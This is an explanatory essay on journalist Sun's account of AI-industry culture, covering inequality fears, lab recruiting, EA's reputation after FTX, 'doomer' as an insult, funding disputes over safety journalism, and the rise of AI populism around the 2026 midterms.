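Sun believes that most people she knows in the industry expect AI to increase inequality by default, and that young workers are choosing jobs accordingly. Steven Adler, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, told her that people feel they have few chances left to make money, and that some take lab jobs even if they find the work distasteful. Sun heard the forecast of rising inequality from doomers, accelerationists, leftists and libertarians, so it is not a specifically rationalist or EA belief.

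She also thinks that many of these people are wrong about the pace of automation. Programmers have seen AI transform their own work, but software, unlike nursing or sales, is unusually easy to automate because there is a huge amount of training data, the job takes place inside a computer, and anyone can check whether the code runs. Young engineers may therefore be taking jobs at labs to escape a future that their experience with software has led them to exaggerate.

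### Safety as a recruiting message

Sun suspects that some executives voice concern about safety because researchers expect it. She told 80,000 Hours that the best researchers will not join a lab whose leaders don't "pretend to care about safety". She cited Google's promises about an ethics board and military uses when it bought DeepMind, and thought many of Altman's statements about safety were similar.

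If she is right, researchers' beliefs influence what even a cynical executive says. Google's Pentagon deal suggests they have less influence on what the executive later does. But Sun was inferring motives, and she offered no documents or testimony from anyone who admitted to pretending.

By contrast, she told Truex that Anthropic's warnings about jobs were sincere, because they made nobody like the company more, and because Amodei and Altman softened their language as they prepared to sell shares to the public. This is good evidence that the warnings weren't marketing aimed at the public, but weaker evidence that they were sincere, since frightening forecasts can also impress investors and recruits.

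Sun's evidence is stronger on private conversations, which are a better guide than public statements. Her industry sources were more worried about jobs in private and "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic." Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, described the same pattern for the risk of extinction. In a statement quoted by Solnit (2026) in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear privately.

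### The movement of talent

Sun worries that the labs are taking people from institutions that ought to scrutinize them. Besides the Berkeley doctoral students who planned to leave early, she told 80,000 Hours about students who had chosen dissertation topics to suit the labs. She also said that "tonnes" of independent writers and policy thinkers in her own community had gone to work there. She thinks technical safety researchers have plenty of money and support, but that journalists and policy advocates have less of both and cannot do credible work from inside a company, because the public will rightly see them as its lobbyists.

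This evidence is anecdotal, but data support part of it. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago summary of research on AI careers, reports that moves from universities to industry accelerated after 2017, driven by young researchers joining established firms. Annual pay for the top 1 per cent of earners in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, while top academic salaries rose only from $301,000 to $392,000.

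These figures weaken Sun's explanation. She thought an ordinary desire for money couldn't explain so large a flow of talent, and blamed the belief that only people with a stake in AI will have economic power. But the exodus began years before the "permanent underclass" became a popular joke, and a pay gap that large could explain much of it. No comparable figures support her account of policy and journalism.

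### Indifference to human control

The most unsettling views Sun reported came from a minority she called "successionist-lite," people who do not mind, or would even prefer, AIs running society instead of humans. At a conference workshop, one man told her that everyone else was worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, but he was worried that "the monkeys," meaning people, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more.

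Another influential figure imagined people without jobs spending their days in virtual reality headsets, watching entertainment that AI made for them. When Sun asked whether anyone wanted that world, he said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what happened to humans next year.

Sun did not identify either man as a rationalist or an effective altruist, and nothing she said about them justifies assuming that they were. The first man said he disagreed with everyone else at the conference. The second expressed curiosity about AIs and little interest in people, which is not quite the same as wanting AIs to take over. Sun worried that it would be hard to agree on safety policy if prominent people did not even accept that humans should control their governments.

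### Should anyone work at a lab?

On Galaxy Brain, Sun described the doomers' dilemma as a choice between helping to build "the less bad superhuman intelligence" and treating any such work as immoral. The argument became much more public in September 2026, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic. After three years at the two labs, he wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to follow Coxon out.

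Critics within effective altruism had made a similar case against Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's argument that Anthropic's leaders broke or quietly weakened safety commitments and lobbied against strong regulation. The critic concludes that employees should treat Anthropic as an ordinary lab in a race, whatever its culture.

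People who stay at the labs reply that some safety research requires access to the most capable models, and that if everyone who is worried leaves, the decisions will be made by people who aren't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. At the time, he put the chance that such technology destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more.

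Sun has not argued that everyone should leave the labs. In *AI vs. the pentagon* she asked employees to consider what they could "build and say from the inside", and in June she told 80,000 Hours that technical safety researchers still had many opportunities. She said that capabilities researchers also want models that behave as intended, and that misaligned models are hard to sell.

The dispute depends largely on how replaceable a worried researcher is. If talent is as scarce as Sun believes, a researcher can slow a lab down by quitting, but one who stays also has bargaining power. If someone equally skilled would take the job, quitting achieves little, and staying matters only if the replacement would care less about safety. So researchers who justify their work by saying that someone else would do it also have to explain why their presence makes a difference.

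## How does she explain the bad name of effective altruists and doomers?

Sun blames much of effective altruism's decline on a financial fraud. She traces the contempt for doomers mainly to Silicon Valley's faith in technological progress.

### FTX and the OpenAI board

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange at the centre of the fraud, in 2019. When Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill had urged him to take a highly paid job and give the money away, which effective altruists call "earning to give". 80,000 Hours presented him on its website as an example, and he later joined the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism's US branch. By 2022 his Future Fund was probably the movement's largest source of money after Open Philanthropy.

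In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX could not pay. Bankman-Fried had let his hedge fund, Alameda Research, use billions of dollars of those deposits. FTX went bankrupt, a jury convicted him of fraud, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

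A second crisis came a year after the collapse, when OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had EA ties. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and both women left the board. Many people in technology blamed the firing on an EA panic about AI. Toner later said Altman had withheld information from the directors and misled them. A law firm's review for the new board attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety.

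Sun has discussed FTX but does not appear to have discussed the board crisis. In her January 2025 podcast with Ramani, Sun said that effective altruism had been the most influential "idea machine" from her student days until Bankman-Fried's fall, which damaged its public credibility. She also thought that competition with China and between companies had left little appetite for slowing AI down. Although she had criticized the movement, she now felt "quite bad" for it. She said its members did rigorous research and made sacrifices, but "selfishness is in vogue" and people kept mocking them for trying to do good. She said she would "buy the status dip" and guessed that a recovery would take about three years.

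Ramani replied that effective altruists had lost status but might have more influence than ever. He pointed to the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Sun had just made a similar point, saying that people from EA had heavily shaped President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Such influence can attract hostility, since companies have more reason to attack a movement once it helps write the rules.

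FTX's crypto fraud cannot fully explain the bad name, because it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, and people with no connection to Bankman-Fried also became targets.

### "Doomer" as an insult

In September 2025 Sun published *are you high-agency or an NPC?*, a satirical glossary of Silicon Valley slang with an entry for "Decel / doomer". She admired the wordplay in "decel", which joins "decelerationist" to "incel", a term for men who resent women for their own lack of sexual success. The word can be applied to anyone who wants any regulation of technology. "Doomer" had meanwhile reached Washington. Nvidia's lobbyists used the phrase "doomer science fiction" against people who wanted limits on chip exports, and David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, said that August that the doomers' narratives had been wrong.

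Sun explained the insult by listing three beliefs that Silicon Valley's warring factions share:

1. Technology drives historical progress, including economic growth, social freedom and national power. A society that falls behind in science and technology will decline.
2. Success depends on brilliant, unusual individuals, who must be free of bureaucratic or collective control.
3. Markets are the best system ever devised for producing inventions, finding the truth and allocating talent.

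Doomers go against all three because they doubt technology, markets and human ingenuity, and ask officials to slow everything down. So being one is "the lowest-status thing a person can be". Sun added that doomers went on hunger strike outside AI labs but were too soft to last two weeks. She was mimicking the scene, so she may not share its contempt. She did the same when speaking with 80,000 Hours, imagining an accelerationist who says that doomers would have blocked the Industrial Revolution and would still be peasants. In her own voice, she called the label almost a slur.

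The people she was describing partly share the three beliefs. One of her examples of markets finding the truth is the prediction market, in which people bet on future events. Rationalists have championed these markets for years, and Hanson was an early advocate. Doomers also agree that technology is immensely powerful, which is why they fear it. They offend mainly by arguing that one technology is an exception, so dangerous that governments should restrain the people who build it. This reading fits what Sun told 80,000 Hours, that effective altruists were one of the Valley's tribes and that many of those tribes believe firmly in progress.

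In the same interview she limited the claim about status to venture capitalists and start-ups, and said the insult has less force at the AI labs, where many doomers work. Technical safety researchers also keep their standing among other researchers, partly because pioneers such as Hinton share their concerns. The worst they face is getting "made fun of a little bit by Marc Andreessen". They offer to make AI work as intended, which engineers can respect much more easily than a request to stop.

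Sun worries most about the effect on young people. She sees a rise in "vice signaling", in which founders win attention by appearing reckless. Her examples were Mechanize and Cluely, a start-up with the slogan "Cheat on everything". If caution looks embarrassing, she argued, impressionable young people will avoid careers in safety. On Galaxy Brain she traced some of this style to Donald Trump. Founders on the tech right had told her they admired him less for his policies than as an operator who had remade a party in his own image. She offered no figures on how many people the insult has put off, and safety work does have money and prestigious researchers to help counter its effect.

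### How safety became "woke"

The insult has a different meaning in politics. Sun told Galaxy Brain that accelerationists see doomers as "basically the same as being woke", because both would restrict technology over harms to society that accelerationists consider vague. She told 80,000 Hours that the tech right, including investors and officials such as Andreessen and Sacks, had deliberately linked AI safety to earlier campaigns over discrimination, civil rights and labour. As a result, many American conservatives came to see a safety advocate as a "woke regulator" who wanted Facebook to censor their opinions.

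To explain why this appealed to technology executives, she draws on an interview Andreessen gave to Ross Douthat of The New York Times. Silicon Valley's leaders, she said, are mostly social liberals who will accept taxes but hate being told how to run a company. Under Biden they faced antitrust cases, the AI executive order and closer scrutiny of crypto after FTX collapsed. Their own employees were also demanding that they take political stands. AI safety rules arrived alongside these other demands they resented.

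The association had some basis, because Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government and also directed agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. But the people who held those two concerns were often rivals. Researchers who studied bias complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming.

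Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Sun's account of the tech right explains only Silicon Valley's attitude. The safety community's habit of dismissing job loss, which she criticized elsewhere, probably contributed to the left's hostility.

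### Politico, Tarbell and the question of money

Sun is most protective of people with EA ties who work in policy and journalism. She told 80,000 Hours that Politico had run stories to "witch hunt" anyone in AI policy with a connection to an EA fellowship, so that others could discredit them. She thought the stories had appeared in 2024 or 2025, but the best-known ones ran in late 2023. That October, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies. In December he reported that RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI.

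"Witch hunt" is an unfair description of this reporting. The public has an interest in knowing who pays the people who help write the rules, especially when the funder has strong views about those rules and personal ties to a leading lab. Sun has a better case if officials then used an EA connection as an excuse to ignore someone's arguments, but she named no one this had happened to.

She described similar suspicion in the press. Senior people in the media told her that fellows of the Tarbell Center, which trains and funds journalists who cover AI, were "Anthropic shills" or served some Silicon Valley billionaire. She said reporters also mock colleagues who take existential risk seriously. She partly blamed the crypto boom, whose promoters promised to replace the financial system but produced many scams. Editors now almost always ask her whether a claim about AI's abilities is "just marketing".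 FTX, crypto's most famous fraud, probably further damaged the reputation of effective altruists in particular, because the man who ran it was their most famous donor.

The critics have since continued to raise concerns about money. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argued in the Washington Examiner that Anthropic's allies were backing organizations that warn about AI's harms. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI. On the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026), in *NYTimes*, extended the criticism to Sun herself, faulting her new employer for not disclosing her funding.

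凤凰网 cites a Fox News report that Coefficient Giving has given Tarbell more than $4.7 million. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, whose editor called on 9 November for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. Huang resigned three days later, and the board reappointed him on 23 November. None of this shows that a funder ordered or altered an article, and Transformer discloses on its ethics page that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

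"Anthropic shill" is a poor description of most people who receive EA money. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics are effective altruists, and many safety groups want laws that would bind the company. But EA money does have a financial link to Anthropic, because Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in the company. Sun also has a personal interest in the dispute because she has received a Tarbell grant. But in her Times essay about Anthropic's employees, she asked whether the company could keep its safety mission after selling shares to the public.

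People inside the field have blamed its own conduct more than Sun does. Transformer describes a survey, from about two years earlier, of 17 prominent AI safety experts about their community's mistakes. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, thought the community had relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He said outsiders struggle to tell good intentions from a deliberate pursuit of power when both lead to the same results. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the labs to oil companies. He said that if people terribly worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might suspect that something had gone wrong. On this view, some of the distrust is a reasonable response to what the community did, and better treatment from journalists would not remove it.

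### AI populism

Distrust of powerful insiders is also central to AI populism. In *AI populism's warning shots* (April 2026), Sun wrote that AI populists see AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" and do not much care whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are safer.

Sun watched the movement grow during two trips to Washington. In February she sat in closed meetings where opposing political camps described their upcoming campaigns, and concluded that one side had the money and the other had the people. By late March, she found that policymakers who had seemed paralysed were scrambling for an AI agenda. In *AI Populism* (2026), a Bankless podcast interview, she said that AI ranked only 29th of 39 voter concerns in Blue Rose's February polling but was rising faster than any other.

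She also saw opportunism in how politicians used AI. She wrote that "because AI" had replaced "because China" as a reason to do whatever they already wanted. Sanders could use it to argue for public health insurance, and the Pentagon could use it to justify more control over private companies.

The Bankless hosts doubted that the anger would last. After FTX collapsed, Senator Elizabeth Warren had promised to build an "anti-crypto army", but few voters cared. Sun answered that AI matters much more to ordinary people. Data centres appear in their neighbourhoods, employers push them to use AI at work, and AI executives predict that it will eliminate jobs. The AI industry's political spending also works less well than crypto's did. A crypto campaign fund had scared off hostile candidates without attracting much public attention. When a similar AI fund attacked Alex Bores, a New York politician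 who supported regulation, he advertised that AI billionaires hated him and, by Sun's account, rose from about third place to roughly level with the leader.

### Why she sympathizes with the anger

Sun told 80,000 Hours that she had "quite a lot" of sympathy for the populists. She thinks they are right that people in Silicon Valley are gambling with other people's jobs and possibly their lives. Most Americans know nobody at a lab or in AI policy. A protest against a data centre may be a clumsy way to make AI safer, but it is one of the few forms of pressure they have.

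She contrasted this with factory automation in the twentieth century. Most factories had unions, so managers had to bargain before installing machines. Managers could promise fewer accidents and tie wages to higher productivity. Most office workers today have no union, and Sun thinks their anger will come out as online shaming or, at worst, violence. She also cited the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people accept technologies that let them do new things, such as the telescope, and resist those that replace their work, such as the power loom. She concluded that only a "grand bargain" that shared AI's gains would settle the conflict peacefully, and admitted she did not know what it would contain.

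Her sympathy does not extend to violence, which has created a new problem for the doomers' reputation. The young man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home had joined an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and had written about existential risk. PauseAI condemned the attack. Sun wrote that AI safety writing was not to blame, but that people should expect public warnings about AI, especially inflammatory ones, to lead to violence. Before the attack, according to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety had parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

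### Should the safety community join the populists?

Sun told 80,000 Hours that the safety community was divided over political alliances. She said people at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wanted to ally with groups that already had a membership and friends in Congress. Others feared those groups would direct scarce political attention to the wrong problems. Sun shared some of that fear, and said legislating on data centres' water use would be "a total misallocation of legislative energy". But she thought popular anger and careful lawmaking might coexist, and said she was less expert in policy than many people in the debate.

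Transformer describes both positions more fully. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the community's main assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation. He fears that a clumsy mass movement would damage both, and that a coalition that took up every cause would eventually drop extinction risk. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. A 2025 poll cited in the article supports both sides. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so the safety community may need allies to get it onto the agenda, but those allies would have little reason to keep it there.

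The November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, gave the alliance-builders some encouragement. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local contests, but that pro-safety campaign groups had done well and the industry's had done badly. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties had talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. McCoy wanted the safety community to take up these everyday concerns, and the Congress that takes office in January 2027 could act on all of them without passing a law on extinction risk.
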